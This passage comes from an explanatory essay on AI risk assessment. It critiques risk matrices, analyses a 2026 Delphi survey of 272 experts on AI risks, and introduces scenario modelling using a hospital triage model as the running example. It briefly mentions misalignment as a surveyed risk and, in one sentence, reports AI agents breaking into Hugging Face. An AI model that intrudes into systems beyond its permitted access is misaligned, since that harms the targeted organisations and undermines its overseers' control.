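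The designer then gives each cell a score or a colour. A common rule multiplies the two levels, which produces scores from 1 to 25 on a five-by-five grid. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, reproduces a US Army matrix whose scores work out as 0.4 times the likelihood level plus 0.6 times the severity level. On that matrix, a catastrophe that almost never happens scores 2.8 and a negligible loss that is almost certain scores 2.6. Multiplying the levels would reverse the order, giving the catastrophe 4 and the negligible loss 5. Wall found no explanation for the weights. He argues that scores and colours mean nothing unless the decision maker sets them, because they express how much someone wants to avoid each outcome.

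Hospitals often receive a ready-made severity scale. To use the Business Services Organisation's *Model matrix* (2026), from Northern Ireland's health service, a risk manager chooses a domain, such as patient safety, and reads along its row until a description fits. The number at the top of that column is the score. An injury that needs little or no treatment scores 1.

### The Australian Government's matrix for AI

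Australian agencies use a matrix to decide which AI projects need a full assessment. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), an officer rates the likelihood and consequence of each risk on a fixed list, assuming only the standard controls are in place. The highest rating applies to the whole project. If every risk is low, the officer may recommend skipping the full assessment, but a second officer must agree. Otherwise the agency has to complete the assessment, change the project until its risks are low, or drop it.

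The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI* contains a five-by-five matrix. Its likelihood levels rise from rare through unlikely, possible and likely to almost certain. For each level of severity, the matrix rates them as follows:

| Severity | Likelihoods rated low | Likelihoods rated medium | Likelihoods rated high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | Rare to possible | Likely and almost certain | None |
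| Minor | Rare and unlikely | Possible to almost certain | None |
| Moderate | Rare | Unlikely to likely | Almost certain |
| Major | None | Rare and unlikely | Possible to almost certain |
| Severe | None | Rare | Unlikely to almost certain |

This matrix gives severity more weight than likelihood, so an unlikely but severe outcome is a high risk, while an almost certain but minor one is only a medium risk. That value judgment is defensible, but an officer who just looks up the cell may not notice it.

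### Poor resolution and reversed rankings

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, compared matrix ratings with a quantitative measure of risk. The examples below use the simplest such measure, likelihood multiplied by severity, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A matrix can't rank two risks with the same rating, even if one is many times larger.

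A matrix can rank risks in the wrong order even when it gives them different ratings. In a five-by-five matrix with equal bands, level 1 runs from 0 to 0.2, level 2 from 0.2 to 0.4, and so on.

| | Likelihood | Severity | Product | Levels | Matrix score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.152 | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| Risk B | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.128 | 2 and 4 | 8 |

B's score is twice A's, though the product of its likelihood and severity is about 16% smaller. This happens because the score ignores where a risk lies within a band, and A is near the top of both its bands while B is near the bottom of both. If A's likelihood and severity both rose to 0.41, its score would rise from 4 to 9, above B's 8.

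The same mistake occurs in the Australian matrix if its words stand for equal bands. Both risks are unlikely, but A is minor and rates low, while B is major and rates medium. A project whose only risk was B would therefore need the full assessment, which a project with only A could skip.

Giving extra weight to severe losses could justify ranking B above A, but it can't explain why the matrix also ranks a third risk, C, above A. Squaring the severity before multiplying gives 0.078 for B and 0.059 for A. C has B's figures swapped, with a likelihood of 0.61 and a severity of 0.21. It also scores 8 on the five-by-five matrix, although its severity and its product of likelihood and severity are both lower than A's.

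### Worse than chance

Cox's most striking result concerns sets of risks in which likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the more likely risks tend to be the milder ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe his example. The matrix has only two bands per axis. It rates a risk high if both levels are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. Likelihood falls as severity rises, according to

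likelihood = z − severity.

Suppose z is 0.75 and the bands meet at 0.5.

| Likelihood | Severity | Product | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 | Medium |

Every low-rated risk on this line has a product above 0.125, and every medium-rated one has a product below it. Whenever the matrix gives two of these risks different ratings, it therefore puts them in the wrong order, while choosing the order at random would be right half the time.

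How well the matrix ranks risks depends on which risks are in the set. If likelihood and severity were always equal, the same matrix would put every pair with different ratings in the right order. Unfortunately, likelihood and severity are often negatively correlated. Vatanpour and colleagues expect this in many if not most uses of a matrix, because people have worked hardest to make the worst events rare. The triage model fits this pattern, with frequent short delays and very few deaths.

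Real risks rarely lie on a neat line, so Vatanpour and colleagues tested the problem on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. The ranks for frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, but every infection that the matrix rated medium still had a larger product of frequency and severity than every infection it rated low. They produced a reversal only after adding four invented infections, based on a curve fitted to the real ones. The matrix rated two of these medium, with products of 0.21 and 0.5, but gave a low rating to a real infection with a product of 3.

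They concluded that the theoretical problem is real but that its practical scope in these data was limited. The test was small, and none of the 12 real infections rated high or very high, so it doesn't show how the matrix handles the risks people most want to get right. The poor resolution was obvious, though, because products in the low category differed up to a thousandfold, from 0.003 to 3.

### Three conditions for the colours

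Cox also asked which matrices would at least avoid the worst errors. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains his three conditions, for a matrix with red for the highest ratings, green for the lowest and yellow in between:

1. **Weak consistency.** Every risk in a red cell has a larger product than every risk in a green cell.
2. **Betweenness.** If likelihood and severity both rise gradually, a risk can't pass from green to red without going through another colour.
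3. **Consistent colouring.** Risks with equal products should have the same colour. No grid achieves this fully, because lines of equal product are curves and cells have straight edges. Cox therefore applies the condition only to red and green. A cell is green if its products reach as low as those in other green cells and never as high as those in a red one. The reverse holds for red cells. Yellow is for cells that mix the two or lie between them.

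The first condition rules out a red cell next to a green one. A curve of equal product would cross their shared edge at a slant, leaving part of the green cell above the curve and part of the red cell below it. A weakly consistent matrix with both red and green therefore needs at least three colours.

Together, the conditions imply that the whole left column and bottom row are green, and that the next column and row contain no red. A three-coloured matrix with three or four bands per axis then has only one possible colouring:

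| Size | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | Left column and bottom row (5 cells) | 3 cells | Top right cell |
| 4 × 4 | Left column and bottom row (7 cells) | 5 cells | Top right block of 4 cells |

With equal bands, the Australian matrix meets the first two conditions but not the third. A rare, major risk has a product of at most 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and no high-rated cell contains a product below 0.16, so this cell should be rated low, but the matrix rates it medium. Such departures are common. An article in the Journal of Petroleum Technology reports that most of the papers it examined had inconsistently coloured matrices, and that some red cells carried less risk than some yellow ones.

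Under Cox's colouring, a matrix with five equal likelihood bands must rate a 19% chance of the worst possible outcome green, because it falls in the bottom row. Few hospitals would accept that rating, and they would be right. The bottom band is too wide, since it includes both 19% and one in a million. Bands that grow by a constant factor, such as 0.01% to 0.1% and then 0.1% to 1%, separate rare events much better. They still allow reversals, because a risk near the top of one cell can exceed a risk near the bottom of a higher-rated cell.

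### One entry, several cells

All these examples assume that each risk has one likelihood and one severity, but an entry on a list usually covers many scenarios. For example, "Lower accuracy for one patient group" covers the 100 extra ranking errors a year that come from poor training data. Nurses correct 50 of them, and the other 50 lead to long waits. Suppose two of those long waits a year have grave results, and one grave result in twenty is a death.

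The hospital scores the likelihood of each of these outcomes by the chance of at least one case in a year. It keeps the top and bottom likelihood bands from the example for general-purpose AI and sets the bands between them at 1–10%, 10–50% and 50–90%. It scores severity using health-service levels, where lasting disability is 4 and death is 5. The chances in the table assume that cases occur independently.

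| Scenario | Cases a year | Chance of at least one | Likelihood | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse corrects the error | 50 | Almost 100% | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Long wait, no lasting harm | 48 | Almost 100% | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Long wait, lasting injury | 1.9 | 85% | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Long wait, death | 0.1 | 9.5% | 2 | 5 | 10 |

The entry does not fit in any single cell of the matrix. An assessor who has to choose one may rate the likelihood of lower accuracy as "almost certain" and the severity of its worst outcome as "death". The entry then scores 5 × 5 = 25, the highest possible score, as if a death were almost certain every year, although the hospital expects one in ten years. Another assessor could make the opposite mismatch, combining the likelihood of a death with the severity of a corrected error, and score the entry 2 × 1 = 2. Both assessors could defend each of their answers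 separately.

The UK's National Risk Register avoids the mismatch by rating one scenario at a time. According to *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021), it gives the likelihood and impact of a "reasonable worst-case scenario". The hospital could do the same, but if it chose death as its worst case, it would report a score of 10 and leave out the lasting injuries, which score 16.

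Giving each scenario its own cell is more accurate, but *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of risk techniques for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, warns that describing risks in more detail produces more of them, each with lower ratings. Suppose the hospital splits the lasting injuries equally among four medical complaints. An injury from each complaint now has a 38% chance of occurring in a year, which is likelihood 3, so the hospital has four entries at 12 instead of one at 16. With twenty complaints, it would have twenty entries at 8.

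After a risk is split into parts, nobody can add the parts' ratings back together, as with the verbal ratings of environmental risks. The Australian rule takes the highest rating, so a project with eight medium risks rates no higher than a project with one. But the rule uses a fixed list of risks, which stops an officer from lowering a rating by splitting a risk.

The grid doesn't show overlap between entries either. If the hospital also plots "overreliance by nurses", the same long waits and the same death will appear on it twice.

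### Matrices for discussion and screening

Defenders of matrices usually say that they were never meant to give an exact order. Julian Talbot (2018), a practitioner, acknowledges many of their limitations but values them for keeping a workshop on track and for provoking discussion, which he thinks is sometimes more useful than the rating. Vatanpour and colleagues also want to keep matrices, as long as the results are only one input to a decision. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* strongly recommends matrices to companies that don't yet use them.

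This is a convincing argument for discussing the scores. If a nurse puts a long wait at severity 4 and a data scientist puts it at 2, their disagreement is worth an hour of the hospital's time, even though the cell boundaries are arbitrary. The hospital would lose most of this benefit if it recorded only the final score. It should also record the scenario each person had in mind, which would expose any score that combines the likelihood of a mild outcome with the severity of a death.

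The evidence that matrices present risks clearly is weaker. Sutherland and colleagues ran two online experiments with a total of 2,699 participants and found that a matrix was not always better than a short text. Labelling the levels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5 helped when each band stood for values five times as large as the last. The first experiment tested members of the public on invented flood risks, so professionals who use matrices every week may do better.

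Screening is a harder case because it relies on the ratings. In a matrix that meets Cox's first condition, no green risk is larger than a red one, so the matrix can separate the extremes if the estimates are right. The danger is at the boundary between low and medium, because a low rating can end the inquiry. Under the Australian guidance, officers should choose the higher rating when they are uncertain or disagree, which is sensible for screening. An officer who can't tell whether A's likelihood and severity are 0.39 or 0.41 would rate it medium and look further. The same rule would make a priority list unreliable, because the least understood risks would rise to the top whether or not they were large.

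In a reply to Cox, Julian Talbot objects that Cox's paper uses poor definitions of consequence and has no proper table of likelihoods. Better definitions would help two assessors choose the same level, which would answer part of Cox's complaint that users can give the same risk opposite ratings. Better definitions would not correct the order of A and B, whose likelihoods and severities are known to two decimal places. Cox also objects that an organisation can't work out from ratings how to divide its resources, but this is a separate problem about ranking actions.

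Anyone with figures as good as those for A and B should simply multiply them. For cases with less data, Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, recommends either a very simple calculation with rough numbers or the informal judgement of experts, which at least doesn't make subjective judgements look objective. The hospital could estimate that lower accuracy causes "one to four lasting injuries a year" instead of choosing a likelihood of 4. The range is just as uncertain as the level, but the hospital can compare it with next year's count.

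## What a survey of 272 experts ranked

A panel can also estimate probabilities directly instead of using the bands of a matrix. In June 2026, Alexander Saeri and colleagues published such estimates for the 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. By the experts' average estimate, 18 of the 24 subdomains each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030.

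### Three anonymous rounds

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which each expert answers alone, sees a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor or a confident speaker to sway the rest than in a face-to-face discussion. Repeating the questions also removes disagreements caused only by misread definitions. But experts who read the same arguments can also converge on the same mistake.

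The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. In the later rounds, participants saw charts of the ratings, other people's comments and summaries of those comments. The forms contained each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave a rating unchanged. Of the 272 participants, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

The researchers recruited experts through a database they had compiled, nominations from participants, a public form for volunteers and professional networks. They invited 826 people through the database and nominations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Participants needed two years' experience in a relevant role or three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. The panel included people from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region came from North America or Europe. Only nine people said they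 worked for a company that develops frontier AI.

Experts rated the severity of an entry only if they considered themselves knowledgeable about it, as 163 did for lack of transparency, 120 for dangerous capabilities and 34 for environmental harm. Different but overlapping groups therefore rated the 24 entries, and few if any of the 272 experts compared the severity of all of them.

### One hundred points over five levels

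According to MIT FutureTech, experts answering the main question estimated how likely each of five levels of harm was "to occur from" the named risk over the next five years. They divided 100 percentage points among negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic harm.

They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as before and add no AI-specific measures. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

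Spreading points over the levels solves one problem of the risk matrix, because an expert who expects modest harm but fears a disaster can report both. Suppose an expert gives the five levels 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 points. The mean severity is

(0.1 × 1) + (0.2 × 2) + (0.4 × 3) + (0.2 × 4) + (0.1 × 5) = 3.0

An expert who put 50 points on "negligible" and 50 on "catastrophic" would also produce a mean of 3.0, so the mean should be reported alongside the probability of catastrophe. Taking a mean also assumes that the levels are equally far apart, but an ordinal scale only gives their order.

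These are the five entries with the highest mean severity:

| Entry | Mean severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
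| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 7% |

The last figure for false information comes from PPC Land, a trade publication.

The order within the top five means very little. The first and fifth means differ by only 0.05, which is how much an expert's own mean would change if they moved five of the 100 points up by one level. The intervals for catastrophe are also wide, and all five contain the range from 16.9% to 18.1%.

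Which risks make the top five depends on the measure. PPC Land reports a 17% chance that environmental harm will be catastrophic under business as usual. For AI misalignment, meaning AI that acts against human goals or values, mitigations lower the chance by 8 percentage points to 9%, so it must also start at about 17%. Both risks are more likely than false information to cause a catastrophe, though false information has a higher mean severity. Readers can sort the list in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View* by mean severity, by the share of points on any level or by the effect of mitigations.

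### The 10% line

The 18 entries at or above 10% include the top five, misalignment, governance failure, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing the entries and warn that small changes in the definitions of harm could move an entry across that level. False information is in the top five, but its interval extends below 10%.

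However, the researchers also write that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many risk governance frameworks, citing American dam safety guidelines. MIT Sloan went further in its announcement, describing the risks as "far above standard tolerability thresholds". But dam engineers can inspect the dam and study the record of similar ones, whereas the survey's percentages, by the researchers' own account, summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The percentages are a good reason to investigate a risk, but someone would have to show that they are roughly accurate before comparing them with an engineering limit.

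With pragmatic mitigations, the mean severity of every entry fell by 0.36 to 0.53. Five entries still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, three at 12% (dangerous capabilities; weapons and cyberattacks; environmental harm) and two at 11% (power centralization; inequality and unemployment). Competitive dynamics, which shared the highest mean severity under business as usual, fell to 7%.

The researchers caution that an entry may have dropped more only because it started higher, so the larger drop for competitive dynamics doesn't establish that mitigations work best against it. They also defined the mitigations in a single sentence, because a specific figure such as a share of national income might have steered the answers. As a result, one expert may have imagined a few company policies and another an international treaty.

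### What counts as a catastrophe

The rubric defines the five levels for ten areas of harm: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. If a risk could cause several types of harm, experts were to use the highest level that any one type reached. This rule treats a given level as equally bad in every area.

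The thresholds for deaths and money show how far the areas can diverge:

| Boundary | Deaths | Financial loss | Implied value of a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of "severe" | 100 | $100 million | $1 million |
| Top of "severe" | 1 million | $10 billion | $10,000 |
| Bottom of "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The implied value of a death falls by a factor of 100 within one level, then rises tenfold at the next. If each death were valued at $5 million, as in the earlier example, a million deaths would equal a loss of $5 trillion, 50 times the financial threshold for a catastrophe. A reader who pictures a million deaths on seeing "21.5%" may therefore be imagining something far worse than some of the experts had in mind.

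Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, which is also at the catastrophic level, may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. If they had limited the survey to deaths and money, the experts would have had no direct way to rate discrimination or loss of privacy. They think a proper scale would need its own Delphi study.

The rubric also has no level for a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion. "Catastrophic" began at $10 billion in an early test with six experts, who found this too low because some risks already cost more than that each year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of "severe" at $10 billion. One participant asked which level to choose for a loss in the gap. An expert who saw a 15% chance of a $50 billion loss, and no chance of anything worse, could report the chance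 of catastrophe as either 0% or 15%.

The experts also didn't all measure losses over the same period. One wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already far exceed a catastrophic level of $20 billion a year. This expert had apparently divided $100 billion by the survey's five years and added up the losses from every attack. On that reading, a catastrophe is almost certain even without a single large disaster. The average estimate for weapons and cyberattacks was only 21.0%, so most other experts must have read the threshold differently or thought AI was responsible for much less of the damage.

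Experts also disagreed about whether to subtract benefits. One pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would lose $100 billion if they were out of work for a year, even if AI made society better off overall. Another asked whether harm meant all the damage from an AI system or only the damage beyond what would have happened without it. The triage model's harm would include every long wait after a ranking error under the first definition, but only the waits that nurses working alone would have prevented under the second.

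AI welfare, the possible mistreatment of AI systems that can suffer, had no suitable column. The researchers told experts to adapt the column on human rights, but many found this difficult. The researchers left the entry out of the main charts and warned against taking its low ratings as a sign that the risk is unimportant.

### Severity and concern

The researchers also asked all 272 experts, whatever their field, to choose up to three entries that concerned them most. If the choices had been spread evenly, each entry would have appeared on at most 12.5% of the experts' lists. The entry for weapons and cyberattacks appeared on 26.8%, power centralization on 23.5%, disinformation and influence on 22.1%, and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality on 21.6% each.

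Overreliance and unsafe use came 8th among these concerns but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks outside an expert's own field may come to mind more easily, or that experts care about things the rubric leaves out. The second explanation fits overreliance well. One expert who chose overreliance described a slow loss of human judgement that is hard to reverse once institutions depend on AI, but none of the rubric's ten areas of harm covers the loss of judgement or skill. The hospital's nurses could forget how to rank patients without the model, and this would not count as harm under the rubric until a patient was harmed.

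The division into categories affects this list too. "Disinformation and influence" covers deliberate campaigns, which can cause "loss of consensus reality", where people no longer share the same facts. A merged category would have appeared on between 22.1% and 43.7% of lists, depending on how many experts chose both, and would have ranked first if it appeared on more than 26.8%.

### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

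Experts also rated seven kinds of actor and 14 economic sectors on five-point scales. They rated the users of AI and the people affected by its decisions most vulnerable, with medians of 4 or 5 for nearly every entry. They assigned most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors overall. Health care received a median of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance.

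The researchers counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and most matched it exactly. Among ratings of actors as "extremely vulnerable", 81% met this test, compared with 14% of "moderately vulnerable" ratings. The researchers set no such test for severity, and experts disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes. An average of about 21% could come from a panel in which everyone says 21%, or one in which a fifth say 90% and the rest say 4%.

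Some of the disagreement about vulnerability was about where the event ends and the harm begins. One expert objected to rating users as highly vulnerable to attacks on AI systems, arguing that attackers target developers and the organisations that deploy the systems, and that the damage reaches users only afterwards. Those who rated users highly vulnerable were presumably thinking of that later damage.

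"Responsibility" also combined an actor's duty to address a risk, its ability to do so and its part in causing the harm. One fraud expert gave regulators a low rating, reasoning that a judge is not responsible for the crimes that come to court. Another person could agree with this expert on the facts, including that regulators cause little fraud, and still rate them high because they have a strong duty to prevent it.

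### Five entries, four kinds of thing

The top five entries belong at different points in a scenario:

| Entry | What it is | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | A cause | A race makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems |
| Dangerous capabilities | A hazard | A model can have the ability to design a weapon before anyone uses it |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Mainly a hazardous event | Someone uses AI to attack, although the entry also covers developing the weapon |
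| False information | A hazardous event | A system gives a false answer, which harms someone who acts on it |
| Power centralization | A consequence | Control collects in the hands of those who own powerful systems |

One catastrophe can therefore count under several entries. Suppose two companies race to release a model, and one skips a safety test. The model is very good at finding weaknesses in computer networks, and criminals use it to cut off electricity in several countries, an outcome the rubric classes as catastrophic. Experts on competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks would all be right to include this scenario in their estimates.

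The researchers accept that these entries overlap. They classify a harm under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could also come from misalignment or an accident. But they concede that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. They also list as a limitation that the taxonomy "forced distinct labels". Yet in their supplementary material, they say one reason they chose the taxonomy was that its designers meant it to be mutually exclusive. Slattery and colleagues do not claim that its domains are mutually exclusive.

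The experts' comments show that they handled the overlap differently. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it directly causes other harms, especially through races between developers and unsafe releases. Another rated lack of transparency low, reasoning that its effects should be counted under the risks it leads to. A third described multi-agent risks as a catalyst for other risks. Under the first expert's approach, lack of transparency would probably have received a much higher rating.

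Discussion did not necessarily solve this. One expert revised the rating for competitive dynamics after reading other people's comments, because they had come to think that severe harms can be traced back to it. The reasoning is sound, but if the experts on those harms leave their ratings unchanged, the same catastrophes count under more entries than before.

### The chance of at least one catastrophe

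The study did not assess the combined probability of the top five entries. The researchers warn against inferring a high probability of at least one catastrophe from the 18 entries at or above 10%, since catastrophes under different entries are likely to be correlated. The following calculation is therefore only an illustration. It takes the five average estimates as true and applies the Boole–Fréchet inequalities.

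The chance that at least one of the five entries leads to a catastrophe is then at least 21.5%, the largest single estimate, and at most the sum:

21.5 + 16.6 + 21.0 + 18.0 + 12.8 = 89.9%

If the five were independent, it would be

1 − (0.785 × 0.834 × 0.790 × 0.820 × 0.872) = 0.63, or 63%

The overlap makes the upper limit implausible, but the ratings don't show how far below it the answer lies. Independence is also a poor assumption, because a race between developers can cause several of the other problems.

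The sum, 0.899, is the expected number of entries under which a catastrophe occurs, not the expected number of catastrophes. The power cut is a single event, but it would be counted three times because it falls under three entries.

With pragmatic mitigations, the same calculation gives a range of 12% to 49%, and 40% assuming independence. Each of the five estimates falls by more than four percentage points, but the new range overlaps the old one. The ratings alone therefore do not determine how much mitigations would reduce the chance of at least one catastrophe.

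Combining the estimates is also a problem because different experts rated different entries. Specialists in dangerous capabilities might have given competitive dynamics a much lower figure than specialists in competitive dynamics did. The five averages may not match any one person's beliefs, and possibly nobody on the panel would accept the combined figure.

### Are the experts too worried?

The choice of respondents may have biased the ratings toward greater concern. People who study AI risk for a living were probably unusually concerned about it to begin with, and they may be more willing than others to fill in a long survey about it. Letting people rate only their own fields could strengthen this bias, since each entry is then rated by those who found it important enough to study. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these problems and cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes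 much higher probabilities than superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

The survey used specialists anyway because telling 24 technical risks apart requires knowledge that general forecasters lack. This reason justifies the comparisons between risks better than it justifies the percentages. If every specialist doubled the true probability, the order of the risks would stay the same. But the order could be wrong if specialists in some fields exaggerated more than those in others, and the survey cannot rule that out because specialists rated the risks in their own field.

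Many of the experts also co-authored the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, and some may work for organisations with an interest in AI policy. The researchers say they collected the ratings anonymously and that no author with a competing interest took part in the design or analysis. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to the paper, did not influence the collection, analysis, interpretation or reporting of the data.

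The researchers support their percentages by reporting that their results agree with estimates on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That is a loose test, since an estimate of 20% would pass even if forecasters said 2%. The forecasting question they cite also concerns a different outcome, either 1,000 deaths (a thousandth of the survey's threshold) or a loss of $200 billion (twice the survey's threshold).

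The survey's figure of 21.5% is at least sixty times higher than those from forecasting tournaments, which range from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but the definitions of catastrophe differed. The tournament that the researchers discuss set the threshold at more than 800 million deaths, while the survey set it at one million and also counted financial losses, surveillance and the collapse of democracy. A forecaster could consistently put the chance of 800 million deaths at 0.1% and the chance of a $100 billion loss at 20%. Both groups would have to answer the same question, with the same definition of catastrophe, to show how much of the gap is real disagreement.

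The experts gave their last ratings in November 2025, eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Some might have given higher estimates for dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks or both if they had known about the intrusion.

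## Modelling scenarios instead of scoring entries

In the survey of 272 experts, one power cut could count under three entries, so nobody could add the entries up. A scenario model counts the power cut only once. The model's basic unit is a course of events, and causes such as a race between developers are steps within it. An analyst can then use the scenarios that contain a cause to work out how much it contributes.

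### From final harms back to causes

The hospital could build a scenario model in four steps:

1. **Choose the final harms.** The hospital chooses death or lasting injury from late treatment, "grave harm" for short. Waiting time stays out of the total because it matters here only through the injuries it causes.
2. **Trace the paths to them.** An urgent patient may wait two hours longer because a nurse accepts a low ranking or because the scanner breaks down.
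3. **Estimate each step, given the earlier ones.** The hospital needs the share of errors about the poorly represented group that nurses accept, not the share they accept on average.
4. **Multiply along each path and add up the paths.**

Suppose 4% of two-hour delays end in grave harm. The scanner breakdowns delay 35 patients a year by two hours each, for a total of 70 hours.

| Path | Patients affected a year | Share who wait two hours longer | Share of those who suffer grave harm | Grave harms a year |
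|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor data causes a low ranking | 100 | 50% | 4% | 2.0 |
| Something else causes a low ranking | 200 | 12.5% | 4% | 1.0 |
| Scanner breaks down | 35 | 100% | 4% | 1.4 |
| Total | | | | 4.4 |

The sum is correct because no patient is on two paths. If a low ranking and a broken scanner delayed the same patient, that combination would get its own row.

"Overreliance by nurses" is a step in the first two paths, so the hospital can see that it plays a part in 3.0 of the 4.4 harms. Because it has no row of its own, it adds nothing to the total.

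How finely to divide a path is a matter of judgement. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that small steps are easier to estimate and show where a path is hardest to complete. But dividing a stage into named routes will miss some routes, which an expert estimating the whole stage can allow for. They therefore leave a stage whole when they have data on its outcome but not on how it came about. The hospital can count how many low rankings nurses accept but can't see why each nurse accepts them, so it should keep acceptance as one step.

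### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers draw such paths as trees. A fault tree starts from an unwanted "top event" and works backwards to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough. An event tree starts from an initiating event and works forwards, branching wherever a safeguard may work or fail. A bow-tie diagram joins a fault tree to an event tree. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a common combination in which an event tree sets out the sequence and fault trees give the probability that each safeguard fails.

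At the hospital, the top event could be "an urgent patient waits two hours longer". An OR gate below it has two branches. One is a scanner breakdown when the patient needs a scan. The other is an AND gate that joins a low ranking and a nurse's acceptance of it.

Analysts use a fault tree to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that produce the top event. The two minimal cut sets here are the breakdown alone and the low ranking together with its acceptance. All three failures together would also delay the patient, but that set isn't minimal because the breakdown is already enough. If a minimal cut set has only one member, no safeguard prevents that failure from causing the top event.

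An event tree that starts with the 100 data-related errors has two branching points. At the first, nurses correct 50 errors and accept the other 50. At the second, 2 of the 50 patients who then wait suffer grave harm and 48 do not.

### A Bayesian network for the triage model

Trees are awkward when one condition affects several steps. A Bayesian network handles this better. It is a diagram in which each node is an event or a state and arrows run from influences to what they influence. Each node has a table that gives its probability for every combination of states of the nodes pointing to it. The hospital's network could have these arrows:

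- "Poor training data" and "patient's group" point to "model ranks patient too low".
- "Model ranks patient too low", "patient's group" and "crowded department" point to "nurse accepts the ranking".
- "Nurse accepts the ranking" and "scanner out of order" point to "two-hour delay".
- "Two-hour delay" and "crowded department" point to "grave harm".

Crowding is a single factor in the model, but it affects both how often nurses accept a ranking error and how often the resulting long wait ends in grave harm. Suppose half of the 300 ranking errors happen when the department is crowded. Nurses accept 40% of those and 10% of the rest, which makes 60 long waits at crowded times and 15 at quiet ones. If 4.5% of the crowded-time waits and 2% of the quiet-time waits end in grave harm, the total is 2.7 + 0.3 = 3 harms a year. An analyst who ignored crowding might average 4.5% and 2%, apply the result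 to all 75 waits, and expect only 2.4 harms. That is too low because most long waits happen at crowded times, when they are also more dangerous.

Ignoring a shared cause can instead overstate the chance of at least one event. Suppose the hospital's computer network has a 10% chance of failing on a given day. A failure has a 50% chance of delaying blood results and, independently, a 50% chance of delaying scans. Each path from network failure to delay has a 5% chance. If the paths were independent, the chance of at least one delay would be 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. But both paths start with the same failure, which has a 75% chance of causing at least one delay, so the correct figure is 10% × 75% = 7.5%. For this reason, Murray and colleagues calculate a shared node once instead of combining the finished paths.

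Analysts can also reason backwards through a network. Of the 110 patients a year who wait two hours longer, 50 do so because of poor data. If staff know only that a patient waited longer, the chance that poor data caused the delay is 45%. If they then learn that the scanner was working, the chance rises to 50 out of 75, or 67%.

The arrows in a Bayesian network cannot form a loop. If long waits keep beds occupied and so cause more long waits, the hospital needs a separate copy of the network for each time period, with arrows from one period to the next.

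### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

In the nuclear industry, probabilistic risk assessment means identifying the sequences of events that could damage a reactor's core and estimating how likely each one is. In April 2025, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues applied the method to AI systems in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They describe two difficulties. The first is that nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as engineers can divide a power grid into lines and transformers. The second is that an AI system may fail in ways its designers never included in a tree of possible failures.

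Their assessors therefore start from aspects of the system, in four categories:

| Category | What it covers | Example for the triage model |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the system can do | Ranking patients by urgency |
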